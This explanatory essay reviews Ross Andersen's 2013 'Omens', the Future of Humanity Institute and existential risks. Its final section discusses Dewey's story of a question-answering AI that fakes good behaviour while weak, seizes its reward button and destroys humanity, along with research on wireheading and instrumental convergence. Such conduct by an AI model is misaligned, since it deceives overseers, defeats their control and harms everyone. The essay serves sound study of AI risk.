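# "Omens": Ross Andersen's 2013 essay on human extinction and the Future of Humanity Institute

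## What is "Omens", and who speaks in it?

*Omens* is a long essay by the journalist Ross Andersen about how humanity might die out, and about a small group of researchers in Oxford who study the question for a living. The online magazine Aeon published it on 25 February 2013, according to *Existential Risk*, a website where the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists writings on the subject. The researchers worked at FHI, whose founder and director, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, appears at the beginning and end of the essay. In the essay's best-known passage, Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at FHI, describes a machine that only answers questions but still destroys humanity.

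An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 paper. The loss of potential covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. One of Bostrom's examples is a worldwide tyranny whose surveillance is so good that nobody could ever overthrow it. Andersen writes almost entirely about extinction.

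### From an interview to an essay

Andersen had interviewed Bostrom before, in *We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction*, which The Atlantic published on 6 March 2012. In the introduction, he stressed that Bostrom did not oppose technology. Bostrom had long argued for transhumanism, the effort to improve the human condition, and even human nature, by technical means, and he saw technology as a bridge that humans must cross with great care.

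Two of the arguments the essay relies on are already in that conversation, parts of which reappeared in io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*. Bostrom told Andersen that humans have survived natural hazards for more than 100,000 years, so such hazards are unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred, but humans have no such record with technologies that do not exist yet. And if future people matter as much as living ones, even a very small cut in the chance of extinction outweighs benefits as large as ending poverty or curing malaria, because so many people could still be born.

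Artificial intelligence got less attention. When Andersen asked about the more futuristic ways humans might cause their own extinction, Bostrom mentioned machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology together, as technologies that could lead to new weapons systems, and then synthetic biology. The essay, published less than a year later, gives AI more space than any other danger and presents it as a threat even if no human enemy uses it.

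Andersen spent a week in Oxford in December 2012. That month the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a conference alongside AGI-12, a meeting of researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In the essay, AGI means a computational system that can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. Andersen doesn't mention the conference or AGI-12. He presents his visit as a series of conversations in a museum, a coffeehouse and an office, and over dinner. FHI announced "Omens" on its site as an essay about his visit.

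### The institute he visited

FHI was then seven years old. Its first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who became a futurist and then a philanthropist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for the institute. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough quotes Bostrom as saying that this gave him "a little space" to work full-time on big questions.

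The grant covered a few people for three years. Early on, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and the Oxford school named after Martin provided about £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Nobody had to teach. Andersen calls Bostrom's position cushy, which was perhaps fair to the director, but his staff had a harder time. Ough describes temporary contracts and an ugly office building with few windows, and Sandberg recalls that people sometimes took on research of little relevance to pay the bills.

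Some of that early research had nothing to do with extinction. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, especially ways of improving people's mental abilities. By 2010 the institute was winding this work down. Sandberg writes that its members had come to think enhancement would matter little over the coming years compared with global catastrophes and AI. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011, hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher that year, and hired Dewey in 2012. So Andersen arrived while the institute was changing direction. Its members had discussed the dangers of AI for many years, but the subject had been a main line of research for about two.

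Bostrom told Andersen that he had been drafting a survey of existential risks, but the chapter on AI kept growing, and he eventually moved it into a separate document and began there instead. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argues in the book that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and that humanity risks engineering its own extinction if it manages AI's development carelessly.

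Andersen writes that Bostrom began the survey in early 2012, which is almost certainly too late. Sandberg dates the start to 2009 and reports that FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* at the January 2011 conference. Many people attended that conference, which makes it better evidence than a remark in conversation. The difference matters a little for the history because it means Bostrom had worked on AI for at least two years when Andersen visited him, and the views in the essay were less new than they sound.

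In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, complaining in its final statement of "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

### The six speakers

Bostrom provides the essay's framework. Andersen tells Bostrom's life as a conversion story. Bostrom hated school, but at 16 he wandered into a library in a small Swedish seaside town, picked up an anthology of German philosophy and found that he could read it with ease. He then earned three undergraduate degrees in two years to make up for lost time. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes Bostrom's talent for sorting vague and turbulent ideas into categories. Bostrom does this in the essay too, separating natural risks from man-made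 ones and setting the natural ones aside. He also divides the very long-term future into two possible outcomes, extinction and "technological maturity", the state of a civilisation that has invented every existentially dangerous technology and survived them all.

Most of the material on AI comes from Dewey, who was new to the institute. He grew up in Humboldt County in northern California, studied robotics and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and became a software engineer at Google, where he spent his evenings reading academic papers on AI. He wrote a paper about how to choose the motivations of intelligent agents and sent it to Bostrom unasked. FHI hired him a year later. He describes vividly what might go wrong, but is fairly careful about how likely it is. When Andersen asked whether AI was the most severe near-term threat to humanity, Dewey said that he was not sure, and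 called it "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". He kept working on AI risk, and by the time of a talk that Dewey (2017) gave on the subject, he was the officer in charge of potential risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became FHI's largest funder.

Armstrong's single remark compares humans with chimpanzees. The difference in intelligence between them is tiny, he says, yet there are 7 billion humans while chimpanzees are an endangered species. He infers that a fairly small advantage in intelligence can compound quickly and become decisive. Andersen uses the comparison to explain why a machine would not have to be much smarter than people to be dangerous. The comparison shows that a small advantage can become decisive, since it happened once between animals over evolutionary time, but it doesn't show how fast this would happen with a machine.

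Anders Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was one of Bostrom's first hires and later wrote the institute's final report. To explain to Andersen how much there is to lose, he estimates that humans might be able to colonise a third of the now-visible universe, about 100 billion galaxies, before its expansion carries the rest out of reach.

Robin Hanson, an economist and a research associate of the institute, met Andersen for lunch in Washington before the trip. He contributes the idea of the great filter, his name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy.

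The last person to appear is Toby Ord, a utilitarian philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. He and his wife, the doctor Bernadette Young, hoped to give away £1 million over their careers. Andersen sought him out because Ord, who was so careful to give his money where it did the most good, had begun to work on extinction. Ord had not yet decided whether extinction was a bigger issue than global poverty.

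All six worked for FHI or had a formal tie to it. Andersen quotes no AI researcher from outside the institute and no critic of its work, so the only doubts in the essay are his own or ones that the six admit to. This is normal for a portrait of a research group, but it means that *Omens* does not show how far other experts in 2013 shared these fears. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not then see AI as progressing very fast, and that FHI was somewhat unusual in expecting AI to transform the world in the not-too-distant future.

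### The course of the essay

Andersen begins in 1676, when the Oxford professor Robert Plot received part of an enormous thigh bone from a local quarry. Plot thought it came from a giant human who had died in the Biblical flood, but it belonged to a Megalosaurus, a carnivorous dinosaur, and became the first dinosaur bone in the scientific literature. Andersen stood in front of a Megalosaurus skeleton with Bostrom in Oxford's natural history museum. The essay's title refers to the bone, which is an omen because it proves that a whole kind of creature can disappear.

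From there he goes through the dangers roughly in the order they arose. He starts with exploding stars, asteroids and supervolcanoes, none of which worries Bostrom very much. He then turns to human technology, first nuclear weapons, then engineered microbes, and finally AI, which he discusses with Dewey over tea. The essay spends longer on AI than on any other danger.

The essay then widens in scale, when Bostrom says over dinner that he hopes NASA's Curiosity rover will find no trace of life on Mars. To explain why, Andersen describes how far a surviving civilisation could spread and how odd it is that the sky shows no sign of one having done so. This silence is his second omen. He turns afterwards, with Ord, to the moral question of what the living owe to people who may never be born. This order works well in a magazine essay because readers have already seen how large the future could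 be when they reach the argument about its value. But it reverses the logical order of the argument, since Bostrom's claim that extinction matters more than anything else depends on the value of those future lives, and Andersen leaves that premise until nearly the end.

The last scene returns to the museum, where Andersen asks how Bostrom came to study such a morbid subject. Bostrom replies that as a young man he cared about the traditional questions, such as the nature of being and the good life, but gradually realised that they were not equally urgent. Some had been around for thousands of years, and nobody was likely to make serious progress on them in the next ten. He says this helped him to understand that "philosophy has a time limit", and it turned him towards research that could make a difference now.

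### How AI looked in 2013

Andersen's short history of AI is mostly one of disappointment. In the late 1950s the leaders of the field boasted that computers would soon prove new theorems and beat grandmasters at chess. When this didn't happen, the field entered a long winter, and by the 1980s academics hesitated to put the words "artificial intelligence" in a funding application. The field recovered in the mid-1990s, when researchers began to use statistics to write programs for particular jobs, such as searching the web or winning the quiz show Jeopardy. Andersen writes that nobody had come close to AGI, and that computer science could be ten paradigm-shifting insights away from it, each of which might take an Einstein. He gives no source for the figure, which is probably best read as meaning that AGI was a long way off but not infinitely far.

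He did see signs of progress. In 2012 a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had made what Andersen calls a huge breakthrough in deep learning. This technique trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons, and engineers were using it for computer vision and speech recognition. Andersen asked Dewey whether this gave him pause. Dewey said the research was important but thought the really impressive results were hidden in AI journals, and he pointed to a program from the University of Alberta that had learned to play Pac-Man. Its makers had replaced the usual overhead view with one from ground level inside the maze, where ghosts and pellets could be around any corner. They did not tell the program the rules, but they punished it when a ghost caught it, and eventually it played pretty well.

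This is an example of reinforcement learning, in which trainers give a system a numerical reward for results they want and a negative reward as punishment. Andersen doesn't name the paper or its authors. Dewey was struck that nobody had built knowledge of the game into the program, and he saw in it "little sparkles of generality", which he said would have been unheard of a few years earlier.

His ranking of the two results has not held up well, since deep learning, which he passed over, drove the field's progress over the next decade. But he was right that learning from reward would matter. Ough points out that Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which every major language model now depends on. In this method, people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward.

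By late 2026 the essay's picture of AI is badly out of date. The same general-purpose models write software, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also answer scientific research questions and prove new theorems, which was one of the boasts that had embarrassed the field. There is no agreed way to count paradigm-shifting insights, so we can't tell how many of Andersen's ten have occurred, but the distance was shorter than he made it sound. Sandberg writes that the advances of the 2010s surprised even people in the field.

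## Why does the essay fear technology more than nature, and why does Bostrom hope Mars is lifeless?

Andersen's ranking of dangers follows mostly from Bostrom's argument, made in their 2012 interview, that humans have a long record of surviving nature but no such record with new technology. He deals with the natural hazards quickly. A star explodes somewhere in the Milky Way every 50 years or so, but no star near the Sun looks likely to explode while the Earth lasts. Astronomers track asteroids, and Bostrom expects that if they found a large one on a collision course, people would launch "an all-out Manhattan project to deflect it". Nobody can stop a supervolcano, but Andersen thinks humans are now too numerous and widely spread for one to wipe them out.

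### How much a track record proves

The essay doesn't quantify the track-record argument. Three Oxford researchers, Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Bonsall, did so in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They assumed that natural causes have a constant chance μ of wiping out humanity in any one year, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). We can rule out large values of μ because they would make humanity's long survival too improbable.

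Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. The true risk is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second, which comes to about 0.1% per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000 a year. A great advantage of this method is that it covers natural hazards nobody has discovered yet, since our ancestors survived those too.

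But only survivors can make this calculation, so our long history may reflect luck that any observer must have had. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found it small in most of them. If the yearly risk of extinction were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it quickly, so their histories would be shorter than ours. The upper bound on the risk fails only if science needs close to 200,000 years to develop and has almost no chance of arriving early. The three find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

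The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. It sets no upper limit on the risk from nuclear war or engineered disease, though this doesn't show that those risks are high. If we apply the same formula to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the looser standard rules out only yearly risks above about 3%, which is too weak a limit to be reassuring or informative. The three instead use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious bound for nature. The one in a thousand is an assumption, and they admit that any estimate of man-made risk relies far more on speculation than an estimate of natural risk does.

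### Toba, nuclear winter and the runaway bacterium

Andersen supports the ranking with three more specific claims, which have fared differently since 2013.

Andersen writes that the Toba supereruption in Indonesia, some 70,000 years ago, cut the human population to a few thousand breeding pairs. He states this as fact, but the hypothesis was disputed then and looks weaker now. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to climate records that show no volcanic winter in East Africa at the time, and to archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. Most great apes did not go through a bottleneck then. In 2024 a team led by John Kappelman reported in *Nature* that people at a site in Ethiopia had also lived through the aftermath, eating more fish as the land dried. This evidence does not rule out a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery. But if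 Toba did not nearly wipe out humanity, the case for Bostrom's ranking is stronger, because nature looks even less dangerous than Andersen thought.

Andersen is more sceptical that nuclear war would cause extinction. He argues that bombs could not reach everybody, so a war could end humanity only through nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks the Sun and kills crops. He doubts that the soot would get that high, because Kuwait's oil fires burned for ten months in 1991 and sent little smoke into the stratosphere. That comparison now looks poor, because since 2017 researchers have watched smoke from huge wildfires in Canada and Australia rise into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed the smoke.

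Famine modelling has also made the possible death toll clearer. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Scientific American reports that a nuclear famine might kill more than 5 billion people within two years, depending on the size and number of the explosions. These models assume a quantity of soot in the stratosphere, so they can't settle Andersen's question of how much would get there, which specialists still dispute.

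Even under the worst of these estimates, some 3 billion people survive. According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment where people live and left the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Andersen's conclusion that a decimated humanity would probably survive a nuclear war is still reasonable, but his doubts about the famine are much harder to defend.

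The third claim is a fictional scenario about synthetic biology. An Australian logging company releases synthetic bacteria in Brazil's forests to gain an edge over competitors, and the bacteria mutate into a dominant strain that ruins the whole planet's soil. Andersen cites nobody for this, and it is hard to see why a microbe that did well in one forest would take over every soil on Earth.

A more serious version appeared in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet, and the scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, thought the ability was at least a decade away. Like Andersen, they feared an engineered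 organism that escapes nature's usual controls, but the danger of mirror bacteria comes from their basic design and doesn't require an unlucky mutation.

### The silent sky

Bostrom also worries about technologies that nobody has imagined yet, just as nobody in the 18th century imagined the atomic bomb. He thinks the night sky might provide evidence about them, though it is hard to see what else could.

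The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the alien civilisations we might expect to have spread across the galaxy and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950, "Where are they?", but it goes back to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in the 1930s. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many of its planets are far older than the Earth, so a civilisation on one of them would have had plenty of time to spread. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) imagines self-copying probes that land on a planet, mine it for materials and launch replicas of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, within about twenty million. Perhaps most civilisations would rather stay at home, but a single one that sent out such probes could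 reach the whole galaxy.

Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the galaxy. The first seven are a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled bodies and big-brained animals with tools. Humanity today is the eighth step and the colonisation of space is the ninth. Biologists have a plausible story for each of the early steps, and technological optimists have one for the last. Since nobody seems to have completed the path, at least one of these stories must be wrong. If an early step is nearly impossible, humans were lucky to get past it. If the early steps are easy, almost every civilisation that gets as far as ours must fail afterwards.

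The origin of life is one candidate for a filter in the past. Another is the step from simple cells to complex ones with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. Life appeared fairly early in the Earth's history, but that doesn't show that starting it was easy. Hanson illustrates why with an example. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the last two would normally take 10 hours and 100 hours. You will nearly always fail. But in the rare cases where you succeed, each of those two locks takes about a quarter of an hour on average, so you couldn't tell from the timing which was harder. Anyone looking back on the evolution of intelligence is in the same position, because every step had to succeed for them to exist.

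A filter in the future would have to stop almost every civilisation. This excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them. AI, the technology that most occupied him by 2013, doesn't fit this description well, because a machine that destroyed its makers might itself spread through the galaxy, and we would presumably see that too.

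### Why a fossil on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hoped that the Curiosity rover would find no life on Mars. If life started independently on two planets around the same star, it must start easily, and the difficulty of starting life is no longer a good explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations. The filter is then more likely to come later, perhaps in our future.

The numbers in this example are invented, since neither *Omens* nor Bostrom's article gives any for this argument. Suppose the filter is equally likely to lie at the origin of life, at the rise of complex life, or ahead of us. Suppose the chance of finding independent microbes on Mars is 1% if the filter is the origin of life and 20% in the other two cases. By Bayes' rule, finding them would raise the probability that the filter is ahead of us from one third to 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20 + 0.20), or about 49%. For a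 vertebrate fossil, suppose the chance is 1% if the filter is ahead of us and 0.01% in each of the other cases. Finding one would raise the probability to about 98%, which would make human extinction very likely.

| Where the filter lies | Before any discovery | After finding microbes | After finding a vertebrate fossil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 33% | 2% | 1% |
| Rise of complex life | 33% | 49% | 1% |
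| Ahead of us | 33% | 49% | 98% |

Failing to find life on Mars would be much weaker evidence than finding it. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit", but with the same numbers, a thorough search that found no microbes would lower the probability of a filter ahead of us only from 33% to 31%.

The argument also depends on Martian life having arisen independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth and could have carried microbes too. If Martian life shared an ancestor with ours, finding it would not show that life starts easily.

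### The reply from inside the institute

The most important criticism of this reasoning came from FHI itself. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that there is no paradox to explain. Andersen quotes Sandberg and Ord in his essay.

They criticise the usual way of estimating how many civilisations there are, which multiplies a series of factors, such as the fraction of planets where life begins, using a single best guess for each. Their toy example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the middle value, 0.1, for each, the chance of intelligent life around any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 in 10^44, so an empty sky seems very hard to explain. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the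 galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few of the factors are often very small.

The real factors are far more uncertain. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that the uncertainty spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. Using their own judgement of each factor, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations. Including that evidence raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on how visible one assumes other civilisations would be.

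Their last result matters most for Andersen's "cosmic omen". When we learn that the sky is silent, we should revise our estimate for the origin of life, the factor we knew least about. That estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the estimate of how long civilisations last falls by a factor of two at most. The silence is therefore very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. This would change only if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable turned out to be just as uncertain.

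I think this defeats the omen in the sky but not the one on Mars, because finding independent life there would narrow the uncertainty about the past. It does change the probabilities we start from. Suppose we give 88% to the origin of life, 10% to complex life and only 2% to a filter ahead of us, and keep the other numbers. Finding microbes would then raise the 2% to about 12%, an unwelcome sixfold increase but still far below 49%.

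### What the rovers have found

NASA built Curiosity to find out whether Mars had ever been habitable. The essay wrongly suggests that the rover was meant to look for life directly. Two weeks after Aeon published the essay, NASA announced that ancient Mars could have supported microbes. According to Space Daily's *Mars lost its global magnetic field, most of its thick atmosphere* (2026), the rover has since recovered more than 20 organic molecules from sandstone about 3.5 billion years old, possibly including a nitrogen-bearing structure related to the chemistry of DNA. Organic molecules contain carbon but can form without life, and these fall far short of evidence for it.

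The stronger candidate comes from a newer rover, Perseverance, which drilled into a mudstone in a dried-up river valley. In September 2025 NASA announced that this rock, Cheyava Falls, held a potential biosignature, meaning something that life might have produced. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) lists organic carbon, signs of ancient water and traces of chemical reactions that could have fed microbes. Gohd's *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (2026) describes a June 2026 report of hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones, the most robust find of its kind in Jezero crater. But according to Inyama's *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (2026), ordinary chemistry could also have made these molecules, and only samples brought back to Earth can settle the matter. The discovery Bostrom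 hopes against has therefore not been confirmed, though it is a little more likely than it was in 2013.

### What extinction would cost

Bostrom argues that preventing extinction matters more than reducing poverty or disease, mainly because of the people who would otherwise never be born. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates that we should expect at least 100 trillion future lives even if humanity never leaves Earth, compared with about 100 billion people who have lived so far. Our World in Data reaches a similar figure by assuming that humans survive another 800,000 years, which would give humanity the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

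Andersen compares preventing extinction with eradicating smallpox, which he says has saved 100 million lives. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves the same number in expectation. If humans colonise galaxies, as Sandberg hopes, the expected number of lives saved becomes so large that nothing else could match it.

In 2013 Ord was still undecided between extinction and global poverty, but he told Andersen that he found it "increasingly plausible that existential risk is the biggest moral issue in the world". By the time he published *The Precipice* in 2020, he had decided that safeguarding humanity's future was the defining challenge of our time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. His estimates for individual risks were 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics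 and 1 in 10 for AI, which therefore accounts for more than half of the total. He presents these as rough personal judgements, and only the natural figure is based on anything like a track record. In a 2024 talk that revisited the book, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but he did not withdraw his view that existential risk is the priority.

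Ord's one-in-six estimate is compatible with a total as large as 100 trillion only if the risk later falls. If the same risk recurred every century, humanity would last about 600 years on average, enough for some 75 billion births at the rate Our World in Data assumes. Ord argues that the present is an unusually risky period that humanity could leave behind for good, but this is a further claim on which the larger totals depend.

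A more basic objection would stand even if the future were certain to be long. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but [are] neutral about making happy people". On this view, a person who never exists loses nothing, so Andersen is wrong to count potential descendants among the "casualties" of extinction. Most of us reason this way in ordinary life. We don't think a couple who decide against having children have deprived anyone of anything.

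The view has problems, though. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. If that child's suffering counts against creating it, it is not obvious why another child's happiness should count for nothing. Derek Parfit raised another problem in the 1980s. Large policies change who meets whom and so which children are born, so most of the people who inherit a ruined planet would not have existed if we had looked after it. If we can wrong only people whom we make worse off, we have not wronged them, and few philosophers are happy to accept that.

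The essay doesn't discuss any of this. Andersen says we are indifferent to distant descendants because the shortness of our lives "limits our moral vision", as though anyone who could picture the far future would agree with Bostrom. But a reader could picture it clearly and still side with Narveson. For that reader, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill more than 8 billion people, and reducing its probability by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them in expectation. Whether that is a better use of money than buying mosquito nets would depend on what each costs, which is roughly the question Ord was asking in 2013.

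## How does a machine that only answers questions destroy humanity?

*Omens* makes its case about AI mainly through a story that Dewey told Andersen. Before telling it, Andersen writes that no sensible community would let an AI run its civilisation, and few would build a "genie" that grants wishes by inventing new technology. But someone might think it safe to build an Oracle AI, which can only answer questions. Bostrom named it after the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess who gave the ancient Greeks advice in cryptic verse.

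### Dewey's story

In the story, engineers train the Oracle by reinforcement learning. They press a button on its side whenever it gets an engineering problem right, and its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future. They expect it to earn presses by answering questions well, and for a long time it does. When people ask how to build a flying car, it adds safety features they hadn't thought of. Its answers help people live longer and get into space. They come to rely on it, so they use it more and tell it more about the world.

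They ask it to cure a rare disease. The Oracle gives them a genetic sequence for a virus that should attack the disease without harming the rest of the body. They make the virus without understanding how it works, and it turns out to be a microscopic factory that the Oracle controls and can use to build anything. The Oracle turns much of the Earth into machinery that guards the button and presses it as fast as possible, then lists everything that might threaten future presses. Humans are probably at the top of the list, presumably because they could switch it off, with asteroids and the eventual expansion of the Sun further down.

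The machine feels no hatred. Bostrom told Andersen to think of an AI as something like a hurricane, strong but indifferent, and Dewey compared humans to an ant colony on a building site. The Oracle must also understand very well what its makers want, because otherwise it could not please them for so long.

For the story to come true, five things must be true. The machine must pursue the reward itself, rather than the good answers its makers want to encourage. It must plan over the whole future. It must behave well while it is weak, because it expects to gain more later. People must act on answers they can't check. And one such answer must be enough to give the machine a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that no one can stop it. The story can't be more likely than the least likely of these conditions. But Dewey tells it as an example, and other routes to the same end might need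 fewer assumptions.

### Where the ideas came from

The button comes from Dewey's earlier work, probably the paper he had sent Bostrom unasked. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a very intelligent reinforcement learner would try to maximise its rewards, whatever its trainers meant the rewards to stand for. The version that circulated online that April had an appendix titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", which Tyler and Welch (2011) discussed in a newsgroup. Welch complained that Dewey had ignored existing research on reinforcement learning, but agreed with the appendix.

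*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the problem with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI learns what to do from a reward signal in its environment. If a person sends that signal by pressing a button, seizing the button is a better way to maximise reward than working out what the person wants, so a clever enough agent will seize it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

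One remedy is to give the machine a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes directly. A machine that values cured patients gains nothing by its own standards from seizing a button. But somebody would have to write down everything that matters, and nobody knows how. Dewey therefore proposed a "value learner", which is uncertain about the right utility function and treats what it observes as evidence about it. It chooses the action a that maximises

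Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a possible course of events and U is a possible utility function. The machine considers everything that might happen after an action, scores each outcome by every utility function that might be right, and gives more weight to the functions better supported by the evidence. If a button press is only evidence that people liked an answer, the machine learns nothing by pressing the button itself.

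*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this into a concrete scheme, after describing several earlier proposals, including Dewey's, as speculative or vague. A gap remains because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, a machine whose goal is to satisfy people might drug them to make its job easier. The Oracle in the essay has no such safeguard, since it is the kind of machine Dewey's paper warned against.

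The rest of the story follows two of Bostrom's theses. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends, with some caveats, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could therefore be brilliant at medicine and care only about a button. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. These include staying in operation and acquiring resources, so the Oracle could want most of the Earth without valuing power for its own sake.

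Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the second thesis is defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that armchair forecasts of this sort have a poor record. This is a reasonable objection to using the thesis to forecast what AI systems in general will do. It is a weaker objection to Dewey's story, which needs only the narrower claim that a machine whose goal is endless button presses would have reason to stop people from interfering.

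### Why "the entire future" matters

A machine that wanted button presses but cared only about this week would probably just answer questions. Whether it would attempt a takeover instead depends heavily on its patience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest work earns 100 presses a day. A takeover earns nothing for the first 1,000 days, then has a 1% chance of earning a million presses a day. If it fails, the machine gets no more presses.

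Reinforcement learning systems usually discount later rewards. If each day's presses count for 1% less than the previous day's, honest work is worth 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 presses in total. The takeover yields an average of 10,000 presses a day, which is 1% of a million, and these would be worth 1 million in total if they started at once. But they start after 1,000 days, and 0.99^1000 is about 0.000043, so the takeover is worth only about 43 presses and the machine goes on answering questions.

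If the machine applies no discount and plans over a million days, or about 2,700 years, honest work is worth 100 million presses and the takeover about 10 billion. The takeover would still be the better choice if its chance of success were only 1 in 5,000. It can also be the better choice for a machine that discounts future presses. With the original 1% chance, the two options break even at a discount of about 0.46% a day, which halves the value of a press every five months.

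The same arithmetic explains why the machine would behave well for a long time. If another year of earning people's trust would raise its chance of success from 1% to 2%, a machine that doesn't discount future presses would lose one year in 2,700 by waiting, but its expected number of presses would double to about 20 billion. It should therefore stay helpful for as long as doing so raises that number. Its makers would learn little from its good record, because a machine that really wanted to help would have the same record.

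An intelligent machine doesn't have to be this patient, though. Developers mostly train language models on separate tasks, each with its own score, and this training doesn't directly reward a model for anything that happens after the task ends. A model might still develop long-term goals, but Dewey simply assumes that his Oracle has them.

### Does training make a machine want its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged the first premise in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward in modern reinforcement learning mainly serves to change the system, by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish when the button is pressed, so training strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and throwing it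 away. It may later learn how the button works, but thinking about the button has never earned it a reward, so the robot has no obvious motive to seize it.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne came to nearly the opposite conclusion the same year, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number representing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can easily test this by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. Once it learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it has a reason to take permanent control of that and to keep people away from the camera.

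The three state their assumptions explicitly. For example, the agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses and must plan rationally when it is uncertain. The weak point is their assumption that the agent chooses actions by predicting how much reward will follow. Their argument is hard to refute for such an agent, but Turner doubts that ordinary training produces one.

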